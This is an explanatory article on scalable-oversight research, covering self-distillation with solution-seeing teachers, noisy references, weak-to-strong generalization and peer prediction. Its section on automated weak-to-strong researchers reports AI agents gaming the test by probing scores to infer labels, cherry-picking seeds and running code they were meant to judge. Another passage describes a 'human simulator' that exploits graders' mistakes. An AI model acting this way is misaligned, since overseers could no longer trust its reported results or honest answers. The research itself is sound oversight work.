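Training with a teacher that saw no solution produced more than half of the best gain. Showing the teacher the polished solution added 1.30 points (95% interval 0.20 to 2.41), but this is not statistically significant after correcting for the six comparisons. On three outside competitions, showing the teacher the complete reasoning produced an average gain of 2.3 points, compared with 4.1 when it saw no solution.

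Robert and Qader urge caution about such gains, because even random training signals can raise the maths scores of Qwen models. The content of the solution did matter somewhat, though. Replacing the polished solution with one of similar length from another problem lowered accuracy by about two points in a single run. With a second model, SmolLM3-3B, after 50 steps the complete reasoning had added two points compared with no solution, but after 100 steps all the students were worse than the untrained model. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) cites another experiment in which a solution to a different problem, even a deliberately corrupted one, kept much of the gain.

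Zhang and colleagues then let the student practise in reasoning mode. With the same teacher and solutions, both models got worse instead of better. They also measured how the teacher's scores affected words such as "wait", "but" and "check". Every form of the solution made these words less likely in both modes, although the student improved in direct mode and got worse in reasoning mode. Pressure against these words therefore can't by itself explain the losses.

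As a further check, they removed or reduced the part of the loss that applied to these words. Accuracy didn't improve, and the student used the words about as often as before, with changes of around 1% or less.

### How far the two studies conflict

The studies agree that a model tends to get worse at unfamiliar maths problems when it practises long reasoning under a teacher that has the full solution. This is the result that matters most to a developer. Kim and colleagues also tried pairing a reasoning teacher with a student that answers directly. Accuracy rose at first, as it did in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, but later fell.

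The two groups disagree about the explanation, but neither has properly tested the other's claim. Kim and colleagues showed that a strong penalty on words that express doubt is enough to cause some harm, while Zhang and colleagues showed that milder pressure against those words can accompany an improvement. Both findings can be true if a student that answers directly expresses little doubt anyway, while one that reasons at length depends on expressing it.

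Zhang and colleagues' attempt to protect the words is also weaker evidence than it looks. They made the change only in direct mode, where there was no loss of accuracy to reverse, and it hardly affected how often the student used the words. They didn't test whether restoring the words during training on long reasoning would recover accuracy. The effect of switching between modes could also have other explanations, because only the first 1,024 tokens of each answer received feedback. That covered all of a direct answer but only the opening of a long one.

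The two teams also used different loss functions, and Kim and colleagues adjusted all of the model's weights while Zhang and colleagues trained a small add-on. Another result suggests that such details matter. When Feng and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B in reasoning mode, standard self-distillation raised its average score on three competitions from 38.6% to 42.8%. Based on the other two studies, the score should have fallen, and nobody has yet explained the difference.

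### What the student could have worked out

AlphaZero, the program DeepMind built in 2017 to play chess, shogi and Go, also learned by copying a better-informed version of itself. Its neural network takes a position and assigns each legal move a probability. A search then uses the network to explore hundreds of continuations, and the number of times it tries each move gives a better set of probabilities. DeepMind trained the network to match these better probabilities, using a cross-entropy loss, then ran the search again with the improved network. This cycle, which researchers call expert iteration, is distillation from a teacher whose only advantage is more computing time.

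The search uses only the rules, the position and the network. The network already has all of this, so the teacher has no hidden facts for the student to average over, and the imitation gap from the door game doesn't arise. The network may still be too small to reproduce every choice, in which case it will blend the choices for positions it can't tell apart. It can also copy the search's mistakes.

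In a simple version of expert iteration for language models, a model makes many attempts at each problem, a program keeps the correct ones, and the model trains on those. Training on the 800 unguided answers in Kim and colleagues' experiment amounts to one round of this. It didn't improve the model, but it did little damage because the model had found every step without help.

Robert and Qader take a similar rule from robotics, where privileged information is safe if the student can reconstruct it from the information it will have when deployed. In one driving experiment, the first agent learned with an exact map of its surroundings, and a second agent with only a camera learned to copy it. This worked because the camera showed most of what was on the map. Tomorrow's weather and the door with the prize don't meet this condition, because the student can't work them out however long it thinks.

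A solution to a maths problem is harder to classify. It follows from the problem, so a student with enough time could work it out. But a language model works it out in its written reasoning, which plays the same part as AlphaZero's search. AlphaZero still searches when it plays a real game, so its network doesn't have to find the best move alone. A student that copies a teacher with the solution may learn to stop reasoning before it has found the solution itself.

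A teacher that has seen the answer can narrow what the student learns, even when the answer came from the student itself. Robert and Qader describe an experiment in which the teacher saw a correct answer drawn at random from the student's own successes. Average accuracy rose from 71.9% to 73.4%, but the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 83.6% to 78.5%. A developer who tracked only average accuracy would have missed this decline. It happened because the teacher usually saw the student's most common method, so rarer methods that also worked became rarer still.

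### Showing the teacher less

The simplest remedy is to give the teacher a hint instead of a solution. Robert and Qader report a comparison in which a strong model taught a weaker one. On a Chinese test of general knowledge, the student scored 63.0 when the teacher had no extra information, 59.5 when it had the final answer, and 71.3 when it had hints for each step without the calculations. A hint such as "find what the top row must add up to" shows the teacher what kind of step to favour but leaves the work to be done.

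That experiment used two different models, so its result may not carry over to self-distillation, where the evidence is less clear. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a one-paragraph summary of the method gained 2.15 points and a list of key steps gained 2.80, no better than the polished solution's 3.10. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) also compares three levels of guidance that leave out the explicit steps, training one student on each.

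A teacher can get more targeted help from a critique of the student's own answer. Robert and Qader describe an experiment by Kara and Ersoy in which a critic model copied the student's correct steps word for word and rewrote only the wrong ones in the student's style. Students whose teacher saw this critique scored 5.3 points higher than those whose teacher saw the reference solution. The reference solution had changed the teacher's probabilities throughout the answer, including at correct steps, while the critique changed them mainly where the student had gone wrong. This method requires a critic that can find the mistakes, and its false alarms would become part of the training signal.

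Developers can also limit how much of the solution the teacher sees. One method uses two teachers, one with the first half of the reasoning and one with the full solution, and trains the student on a mixture:

target = half-solution teacher + 0.6 × (full-solution teacher − half-solution teacher)

This reduced the number of shortcuts the student took by more than 20%. But the full-solution teacher still makes up 60% of the target, so the student still learns much of its style. Another method adjusts how much the teacher sees according to how fast the student is learning, and it raised scores by 0.95 to 2.33 points on three sizes of Qwen3. Robert and Qader warn that a competition such as AIME has only thirty questions, so chance alone can shift a score by several points. Small gains like these therefore need to be replicated.

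Weihs and colleagues suggested in 2020 training an extra copy of the student purely to imitate the teacher. The student imitates the teacher where this copy can predict the teacher's action from what the student sees, and learns from its own rewards elsewhere. In the door game, the copy can't predict which door the teacher will open, so the student learns the code by trial and error. The method beat pure imitation, pure reinforcement learning and simple combinations of the two on a range of navigation and game tasks.

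This test would miss some failures in language models. It detects behaviour that varies with the hidden information, but a teacher that never writes "wait" omits it whatever that information is. A student that copied this teacher would pass the test even at the points where it should have stopped to think.

### Using the solution to predict instead of to teach

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VASPO*, give the solution to a model with a different job. This model, the critic, reads the problem, the solution and the student's unfinished answer. It doesn't say what the student should write next. It predicts the probability that the student, continuing without the solution, will get the right answer. The main training signal for each token is then

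advantage = outcome − critic's prediction

where the outcome is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the critic gives a half-finished answer a 30% chance and it turns out to be correct, the next token gets an advantage of 0.7. If the critic had given it 90%, the token would get only 0.1, because success was already likely.

This use of the solution largely avoids the imitation gap. In the earlier example, the student's chance of success was 0.6 after writing "wait" and 0.4 otherwise. The critic makes its prediction before it receives the next token, so it subtracts the same number in both cases, and "wait" still scores 0.2 higher on average. A more accurate prediction makes the training signal less noisy, but accuracy doesn't affect which token the signal favours on average, even if the solution contains a mistake.

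Wu and colleagues also keep a teacher that reads the solution, but it can only raise or lower the advantage of tokens that training already encourages, and by at most 20%. The table shows the average accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on four sets of maths problems after training with and without each part.

| Training method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with a critic | 53.5% |
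| Copying a teacher that has the solution | 35.6% |
| Critic that has the solution | 55.7% |
| Critic and restrained teacher, both with the solution | 56.3% |

The critic provided most of the improvement. On a wider set of six tests, the full method reached 53.2%, compared with 50.6% for ordinary reinforcement learning and 34.8% for copying the teacher. The untrained model scored 49.8%, so copying the teacher lowered accuracy by 15 points. The ranking was the same for a 7-billion-parameter model from another family. Giving the critic and the teacher only the final answer, without the worked steps, reduced accuracy on the four sets to 54.6%.

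Seeing the solution made the critic's predictions more accurate near the end of an answer but less accurate near the beginning, where many approaches are still possible. It also made them less well calibrated.

Feng and colleagues instead give the teacher the student's finished attempt as well as the solution, and train it before each round of copying. They train it to leave the student's probabilities unchanged if the attempt was right, and otherwise to produce continuations that succeed while staying close to what the student would write. After 100 rounds, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 48.4% on three competitions, compared with 42.8% for standard self-distillation. Showing an untrained teacher the attempt gave only 43.4%, and training the teacher without the attempt gave 42.9%. In a single run with a larger model, the gain over standard self-distillation shrank to 0.8 points.

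Both methods rely on a program that checks the student's final answer against the correct one. The critic in *VASPO* learns from the results, and Feng and colleagues' method needs them to select which attempts the teacher corrects. Standard self-distillation can run without such a check, which would make it useful for essays or research plans, but it then has no way to detect when the teacher's confidence is hurting the student.

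## When the reference is wrong or less able than the model it grades

A developer who has no program to check the answers has to accept the reference's mistakes. Even a well-informed reference is sometimes wrong, and as models improve, the person or model grading them may know less than they do. How much damage the mistakes do depends largely on whether the graded model can predict them.

### The best report against a reference that errs

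Suppose a reference answers yes-or-no questions. When the true answer is "yes", it wrongly answers "no" with probability e1. When the true answer is "no", it wrongly answers "yes" with probability e0. A model that gives "yes" a probability of p then expects the reference to answer "yes" with probability

p(1 − e1) + (1 − p)e0

Under the log score, the model's best report is the probability that the reference will answer "yes", which is p(1 − e1) + (1 − p)e0. Here p is the model's probability that the true answer is "yes", e1 is the share of true "yes" answers that the reference marks "no", and e0 is the share of true "no" answers that it marks "yes". If p is 0.9, e1 is 0.3 and e0 is 0.1, the best report is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.64. With these error rates, the best report stays between 0.1 and 0.7 however sure the model is, because the reference marks "yes" on 10% of true "no" answers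 and 70% of true "yes" answers.

If the model has to answer "yes" or "no" and earns a point for matching the reference, the reference's errors can give the less likely answer a higher expected score. With these error rates, "yes" has the higher expected score only if p is above two-thirds. If the model assigns "yes" a probability of 60%, its expected score is 0.46 points for answering "yes" and 0.54 for answering "no".

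These error rates are averages, and a capable model may be able to tell which questions the reference will get wrong. Suppose that on questions about a popular myth, the reference answers "yes" only 20% of the time when "yes" is correct, and 10% of the time when "no" is correct. A model that is 90% sure of "yes" then expects the reference to answer "yes" with probability 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.19. It scores best by reporting 0.19, or by answering "no" if it must choose, even though it believes the answer is probably "yes". A model that is better at recognising the myth gains more by repeating it.

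### Undoing known error rates

A designer who knows e1 and e0 can recover the model's belief from its report: (0.64 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.3 − 0.1) = 0.9. Liu, Wang and Chen (2020), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, build the correction into the score instead, so that the model does best by reporting its belief directly. They start from any strictly proper rule S and replace it with R:

if the reference answers "yes": R = [(1 − e0) S(q, yes) − e1 S(q, no)] / (1 − e1 − e0)

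if the reference answers "no": R = [(1 − e1) S(q, no) − e0 S(q, yes)] / (1 − e1 − e0)

Averaged over the reference's possible mistakes, R equals the score that S would have given against the truth. In the example, R is 1.5 S(q, yes) − 0.5 S(q, no) when the reference answers "yes", and 1.17 S(q, no) − 0.17 S(q, yes) when it answers "no". If the true answer is "yes", the reference answers "yes" with probability 0.7 and "no" with probability 0.3. In the weighted average of the two scores, the S(q, no) terms cancel, leaving S(q, yes).

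The table uses the log score for a model that believes 0.9.

| Report | Expected log score against the reference | R if the reference answers "yes" | R if it answers "no" | Expected R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | −0.653 | −0.159 | −1.118 | −0.504 |
| 0.90 | −0.896 | 0.993 | −2.669 | −0.325 |

A report of 0.64 gets the best plain log score, while the honest report of 0.9 gets the best score under the surrogate rule. The last column also shows the average score each report would get against the truth.

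The correction makes scores noisier. It multiplies the gap between the two possible scores by 1/(1 − e1 − e0), which is 1.67 here, and so multiplies their variance by 2.8. If both error rates were 0.45, it would multiply the variance by 100. If they added up to 1, the reference's answers would contain no information and the formula would divide by zero.

Designers rarely know the error rates, but Liu and colleagues show how to estimate them from agreement among several references. Let b be the share of questions whose true answer is "yes". For each question, pick three references at random and record how often one, two or all three of them answer "yes":

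one given reference: b(1 − e1) + (1 − b)e0

two given references: b(1 − e1)² + (1 − b)e0²

all three: b(1 − e1)³ + (1 − b)e0³

That gives three equations for three unknowns. If b is 0.4 and the error rates are as before, the frequencies are 0.34, 0.202 and 0.138. Only two sets of values fit these frequencies, the real one and a mirror image in which the references are usually wrong. To choose between them, the designer must know whether "yes" or "no" is the more common true answer. On 14 sets of human forecasts, the method assessed forecasters' accuracy better than earlier methods that also used no ground truth.

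Both the correction and the estimate require conditional independence, and the myth violates it. Suppose the average e1 of 0.3 comes from two equally common kinds of question, one on which the reference never misses a true "yes" and one on which it misses 60% of them. A model that can distinguish the two kinds and assigns 90% probability to "yes" scores best under R by reporting 0.45 on the questions where the reference is unreliable and 1 on the others. The designer could use separate error rates for each kind, but would have to sort the questions as well as the model can. Sharing mistakes also makes the estimate wrong. If the three references always err together, they agree perfectly, and the equations give error rates of zero.

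### Honest answers and predicted answers

Paul Christiano's "human simulator" is a model that has learned to exploit predictable mistakes on every question by answering as a human judge would. In one of his examples, a model sees video of the past few days and answers questions about what will happen next, such as whether Alice will take the train home. People later watch what she did and record the answers for training.

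Suppose somebody will blackmail Alice and the people writing the answers won't notice. An honest model mentions the blackmail if asked, but a predictor, which gives the answer those people will write, leaves it out even though it has the same information about the future as the honest model.

When people answer a question correctly, training data can't separate a model that predicts their answers from one that answers honestly. When people get the question wrong, the predictor fits the data better. Christiano also expects the predictor to be simpler. A model that can forecast events involving people already contains a good model of people, so it needs little more to predict their answers. To answer honestly, it needs rules for translating everything it has worked out into ordinary language. In his illustration, the predictor needs 1,000 extra bits and the honest model needs 10,000.

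He proposed three remedies, to be used together. One is to have the model produce two outputs, an honest answer and a prediction of the human answer, and to require them to agree on questions that people reliably get right. The rules for what words mean then also help to describe how people talk, so the model doesn't have to learn the same information twice. In the illustration, the two outputs take 11,000 bits and the requirement saves 10,000, which leaves 1,000, the same as for the predictor alone. This makes the honest model as simple as the predictor, but no simpler.

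To favour honesty, Christiano suggested adding some questions that ordinary labelling gets wrong and labelling them by a more careful process, with extra cameras, more people and help from AI. A model that predicts the ordinary labels will get these questions wrong. It could learn to predict the careful labels instead, but he hoped that doing so would be more complicated than answering honestly. A better-informed reference could provide the careful labels, and would need to label only a fraction of the questions.

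The remaining remedy is to avoid penalising honest answers. People would compare pairs of answers, and the developer would keep only the comparisons they were confident about. Some errors would get through, but not all of them would matter. For example, a person counting chairs might overlook one behind a table, but the mistake does no harm if the model has overlooked it too. Christiano presented all this as work in progress and expected few of the details to survive.

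### A weak supervisor and a strong student

How often does a capable model really learn to imitate a less capable grader? Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI with a small model in the role of the human. Their experiment had three steps:

1. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new questions. This was the weak supervisor.
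2. They trained a larger model, the student, on those labels.
3. For comparison, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers. Its accuracy was the ceiling.

They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

For example, if the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 90%, and the student reaches 75%, the student has recovered half the gap.

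The models all belonged to the GPT-4 family, and training the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as training the smallest. The table shows what ordinary training achieved and which simple change helped most.

| Task | Gap recovered by ordinary training | Most helpful change |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Confidence loss: nearly 80% |
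| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, over 40% when the models were close in size | Training a chain of models of increasing size |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | About 10%, hardly ever over 20% | First training the student to write such replies: 10 to 20 points more |

Burns and colleagues found that student models nearly always outperformed their supervisors. Results were worst for predicting preferences, the task closest to grading because it is what a reward model does. They measured only the accuracy of these reward models and did not test whether the models would withstand over-optimisation.

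The confidence loss trains the student partly on its own opinion:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's probability + α × student's own answer

The student's own answer counts as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". For the largest students, α rises to 0.75 early in training. If the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student leans towards "yes", the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student can keep its answer. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this method raised the median recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method made smaller students slightly worse, and it relies on knowing roughly how many answers should be "yes".

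Burns and colleagues found clear signs that students copied their supervisors' errors. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within a single pass through the training data. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered 15 points more of the gap on language tasks, but finding that moment required the correct answers. Students also agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have been repeating some of the mistakes. Larger students repeated fewer of them than smaller ones.

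How much the student improved on its labels depended heavily on the kind of errors they contained. The researchers created sets of labels that were equally accurate but wrong in different ways. The student did much better than its labels when the errors were random, but hardly improved on the supervisor when it could easily reproduce the supervisor's reasoning. In the extreme case, the researchers added the supervisor's opinion to each question, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The average share of the gap recovered then fell from around 20% to 0.2% with ordinary training, and from around 80% to 4.6% with the confidence loss.

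That last experiment may be the best guide to human supervision. Language models learn from so much human writing that they are probably much better at predicting people's mistakes than a small model's. The main results may also be too optimistic because the students had probably seen similar questions, with good answers, in their original training text. A test on images avoided this problem because the student had never seen labelled images. The student still recovered 42% or 58% of the gap, depending on the model.

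### When the student learns the errors

Later theory explains why equally accurate supervisors can have such different effects. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) gives the central inequality from one line of work:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − (misfit − ε)

Misfit measures how far the trained student's outputs differ from the supervisor's labels, and ε is an error term that must be small for the inequality to guarantee anything. A student that reproduces every label has no misfit, so the inequality guarantees no gain.

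Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, get an exact result for a simple kind of student, one that fits the labels as closely as a fixed set of features allows. They split the supervisor's squared error into a part that the student can represent and a part that it can't:

supervisor's error = representable part + unrepresentable part

student's error = A + representable part

A is the error the student would have if it trained on the truth. The student beats its supervisor when the unrepresentable part of the supervisor's error is larger than A. Suppose the supervisor's error is 5 and A is 2. If 1 of the 5 is representable, the student's error is 2 + 1 = 3. If 4 of the 5 are representable, it is 2 + 4 = 6. A more accurate supervisor can therefore produce a less accurate student. If the supervisor's error were 3 and all of it were representable, the student's error would be 5, compared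 with 3 in the first case.

The student's labels don't show which of these cases applies. Li and Cai construct two situations in which two supervisors give exactly the same labels and produce exactly the same students, but the truth differs. The first supervisor's student has an error 1 higher than its supervisor's in one situation and 3 lower in the other. No amount of unlabelled data can distinguish the two situations, but a modest number of correct labels can, because choosing how much to trust each of m supervisors involves at most m − 1 unknown quantities, however large the student is. The theorems don't cover ordinary fine-tuning of a whole language model, where training can change the features themselves.

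A student may also fail to learn its supervisor's errors even when it could represent them. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists two explanations from earlier work: stopping training early, and regularisation, which penalises complicated solutions. Early stopping works if the student learns the broad pattern in the labels before it learns the mistakes. In a model studied in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026), the student learns the simpler components of the labels while the more complex ones hardly change. In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani (2025) prove that a student can compensate for a supervisor that had too little regularisation. They also show how a student can learn the easy parts of a task from the supervisor and get the hard parts from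 its own earlier training.

Experiments support the idea that the student's own knowledge matters. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* trained 12 supervisor-student pairs of open models on 15 language tasks. Average accuracy was 75.1% for the students before training, 79.2% for the supervisors and 82.5% for the trained students. The gains were larger when supervisor and student made different mistakes, even after controlling for differences in accuracy (the partial correlation between similarity and gain was −0.35).

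In the same experiments, when the supervisor was wrong but a student trained on correct answers would have been right, the weakly supervised student was right 71.9% of the time, so it repeated more than a quarter of the avoidable mistakes. When the supervisor was right but the student trained on correct answers would have been wrong, the weakly supervised student was right 42.2% of the time, so it was also learning things that training on correct answers had not brought out.

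These results suggest letting the student depart from its supervisor's labels only where there is good reason to. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) emphasises checking whether the strong model can already answer correctly. For supervisors whose training data under-represents some groups, *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) proposes a second round of training on the examples the student is most confident about. Relying on confidence is risky, though, if it comes from a bias the student shares with the supervisor.

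### Automated researchers and a corrected supervisor

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published by Anthropic in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried to have AI agents find better methods. They used a model with half a billion parameters to supervise one with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel and sharing their findings, recovered 97% within five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

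One of the agents' methods, which recovered 78%, addresses the main weakness of surrogate scoring rules by estimating the supervisor's error rates separately for each question. The estimates use clues such as the supervisor's confidence and whether rewording the prompt changes the student's preference. The method then combines the supervisor's label with the student's initial judgment using Bayes' rule.

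For example, suppose the student initially gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and the supervisor answers "no". If e1 is 0.4 and e0 is 0.1 on questions like this, the corrected probability of "yes" is

(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.64

If the supervisor misses only 5% of true "yes" answers on such questions, the corrected probability is 0.18. The student then trains on the corrected probabilities, and the method re-estimates the error rates using the trained student's predictions.

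Another method, which recovered 93%, looked for a pattern in the student's internal activity that gave consistent answers when the two replies swapped places. It gave more weight to examples where this pattern agreed with the supervisor, then rewarded the student for being confident and consistent. A third method, which recovered 75%, trained the student only on the half of the examples whose labels best matched how it already grouped similar texts. All three methods use what the student has already learned to estimate which labels are reliable.

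They therefore depend on the student's initial predictions being useful. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on coding. Their second-best method recovered 75% on mathematics but made the student worse on coding, where its initial predictions were much weaker. When the researchers tried the error-rate method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, accuracy rose by only half a point, which could have been chance. They attribute this to how they elicited the model's initial preferences, which were too weak to correct many labels.

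The 97% figure probably overstates the agents' success. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the score each time, which let them select whatever worked on the test questions. Some changed a single answer and used the change in the score to work out the correct label. Others tried many random starting points and kept the one that scored best. On coding, some agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge. Anthropic disqualified the cheating entries it found. The results on mathematics and coding are better evidence because the agents developed their methods on other tasks.

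Even the honest entries relied on ground truth, because the agents used scores based on correct answers to decide which methods to keep. The student never trained on those answers, but a developer without them could not have run the same search. As Li and Cai's theory would predict, the agents still needed some correct labels to find out which use of the supervisor helped.

### A more capable reference with the same blind spots

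A more capable reference makes fewer mistakes, but if its training resembled the graded model's, it may make many of the same ones. In Kim and colleagues' comparison of 71 models, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of its 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

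People's mistakes may be less alike than models' mistakes. Spiro compares the correlation of 0.77 between models' forecasting errors with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters' errors, but the human figures come from other research and may not be comparable.

Shared mistakes affect both training and evaluation. Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions and the reference on 90. The reference's ten mistakes may be unrelated to the model's, or all ten may be on the 20 questions the model gets wrong.

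| | Unrelated mistakes | Shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Model's wrong answers that the reference rejects | 18 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Model's right answers that the reference rejects | 8 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Model's score against the reference | 74% | 90% |
| J (average gap in reward between right and wrong answers) | 0.8 | 0.5 |

If the model also makes every mistake the reference makes, the reference never penalises a right answer, so it won't teach the model new errors. But it rewards half of this model's wrong answers, and more training with the same reference won't remove them. The developer also sees a score of 90% for a model that is right 80% of the time. The same reference would give only 74% to an equally accurate model whose mistakes were unrelated to the reference's.

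Judge models can favour answers from models similar to themselves. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, nine judge models marked answers from 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, without seeing the correct answers. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the test, where it was right 51% of the time and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

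To measure similarity, the researchers had to allow for the fact that accurate models agree more often anyway. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with unrelated errors, will both be right or both be wrong on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions. Their measure is

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

In the simplest version, if the two models are both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, their similarity is 0.09/0.18 = 0.5. The full version also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the models' probabilities. All nine judges scored models more similar to themselves higher, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy, with partial correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. The effect was generally stronger for smaller judges.

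This can happen even if the judge doesn't recognise or prefer related models, because it may accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. Excluding a model from judging its own work, as many leaderboards do, therefore removes only part of the bias. The experiment can't prove that similarity causes the higher marks, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to a judge without also changing its abilities.

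A developer may do better with a less accurate reference that makes different mistakes. In the example above, the more accurate reference shares the model's mistakes and has a J of 0.5. A reference that is right on 85 of the 100 questions, with mistakes unrelated to the model's, has a J of 0.7. The less accurate reference's errors are also harder for the model to predict, so the model is less likely to learn them. If models keep growing more alike, such references will become harder to find, and outside facts, such as the text of the relevant Colombian statute, will matter more.

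## Scoring an answer by how well it predicts other models' answers

A developer may have several models and no reason to think that any of them knows more than the rest. The developer can still use each model's answers to help grade the others. If two witnesses who have never spoken both describe a green van outside a bank, they probably both saw one. Peer prediction applies this idea by scoring an answer on how much information it gives about other respondents' answers.

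### Why paying for agreement fails

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, introduced the method for reviews of products, papers and proposals, which have no correct rating to check against. Simply paying two reviewers when they agree can reward lying. In a restaurant version of their example, with the same numbers, half of all restaurants are good and please 85% of their customers, and the other half please 45%. Anna dislikes her meal. She now suspects that the restaurant is one of the worse ones, but she still gives the next customer a 54% chance of liking it. If she earns a point for matching that customer's review, she does best by claiming that she liked her meal.

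Miller and colleagues instead convert Anna's review into a forecast of the next customer's review and score the forecast with a proper scoring rule. If she says she disliked the meal, the organiser forecasts a 54% chance that the next customer will like theirs. If she says she liked it, the forecast is 71%. Anna disliked the meal, so the 54% forecast matches her own belief, and telling the truth gives her a better expected log score (−0.69) than lying (−0.75). She doesn't have to calculate anything, but she must trust the organiser to calculate the forecasts properly. Scaling up all the payments doesn't change which review is best for her, so the organiser can also pay her enough to justify eating the meal before reviewing it.

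The organiser has to know all these percentages in advance, which is rarely possible. Later researchers found two ways round this. One is to estimate the percentages from reports on many similar tasks. The other, which Drazen Prelec of MIT introduced in 2004, is to ask people how they think others will answer.

### Who can predict whom?

Prelec's method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than respondents collectively predicted. He and two colleagues later used the same comparison to choose between answers. Many people wrongly believe that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Suppose 60% of respondents answer "yes" when asked if it is, but on average they predicted that 75% would. "No" gets 40% of the votes instead of the predicted 25%, so the method chooses "no". This works because people who know that the capital is Harrisburg also know that others will get it wrong,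 while people who believe it is Philadelphia expect almost everyone to agree. In tests on state capitals, general knowledge, dermatologists' diagnoses and art prices, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote, according to MIT News.

The same asymmetry suggests a test of which of two people knows more. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies peer prediction to language models, and Qiu and colleagues explain the test with a puzzle in slides about the work. If a small circle rolls once around the outside of a circle with three times its radius, how many times does it turn? The obvious answer is three, but the correct answer is four, because going round the larger circle adds a turn. Somebody who knows the answer is four can guess that most people will say three, while somebody who believes it is three has no reason to expect anyone to say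 four. So if Alice can predict Bob's answer and Bob can't predict hers, Alice is probably better informed, and a grader can find this out without knowing any geometry.

The test assumes that both people are honest, reason well and start from the same prior. Without a common prior, someone who is merely eccentric can appear better informed. For example, a person whose private theory gives the answer seven can also predict that others will say three, while nobody will predict that this person will say seven.

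Rewarding people for passing the test also makes cheating easy. If Alice earns points for predicting Bob's answer and for being hard to predict, she can make an honest prediction and then answer the puzzle at random. Qiu and colleagues therefore ask Alice and Bob only for their answers and have a third party make the predictions. Alice earns points if her answer helps the third party predict Bob's.

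### Source, target and expert

Language models suit this third role because they can assign a probability to any text. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu et al., 2024) introduced the first peer prediction scheme to use one. The scheme scored a review of a research paper by how much it helped a language model predict another review of the same paper. On papers submitted to a machine learning conference, human reviews scored higher on average than GPT-4's, which scored higher than GPT-3.5's.

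Two reviews can also predict each other for uninteresting reasons, such as having a similar style or both repeating the paper's abstract. Lu and colleagues therefore had a language model rewrite the reviews in a standard style first. In one version, they also gave the predictor the abstract, so that repeating it would not raise a review's score. This version penalised the machine-written reviews more heavily.

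Qiu and colleagues use the same approach to grade language models' answers to questions. The source is the model whose answer they are scoring, the target is another model that answered the same question, and the "expert" is the model that makes the predictions, though it may be far weaker than the other two. The source's score is

log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

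A program reads off the probability that the expert gives to the target's words, first without the source's answer and then with it. The expert doesn't write an answer. The prompt includes both models' answers to three earlier questions to show the expert how they usually respond. Every model takes a turn as source and as target, and the program adds up the scores each model earns as a source. An expert can also earn a log score for its own predictions, which gives it an incentive to predict honestly, but the experts were not trained in the experiments.

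Subtracting the second logarithm gives a common answer a lower score than a rare one that another respondent confirms. These are the scores for Anna's review.

| Anna's review | Next customer liked it | Next customer disliked it | Anna's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Liked it" | 0.09 | −0.19 | −0.04 |
| "Disliked it" | −0.19 | 0.28 | 0.03 |

One example in the paper is a legal question about when the "best evidence rule", which concerns how to prove a document's contents, does not apply. Ruth answers "collateral matters" and Grace answers "all of the above". Eve deceptively answers "public records" and supports it with a story about a mind-reader. Seeing Eve's answer lowered the log probability the expert gave to one of the other answers from −309.0 to −325.4, so Eve scored −16.4 for that pairing.

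| Answer being predicted | Eve's score as source | Ruth's score as source | Grace's score as source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eve's | 4.7 | 4.2 | 8.2 |
| Ruth's | −16.4 | 15.9 | 1.3 |
| Grace's | −5.0 | 14.8 | 24.3 |
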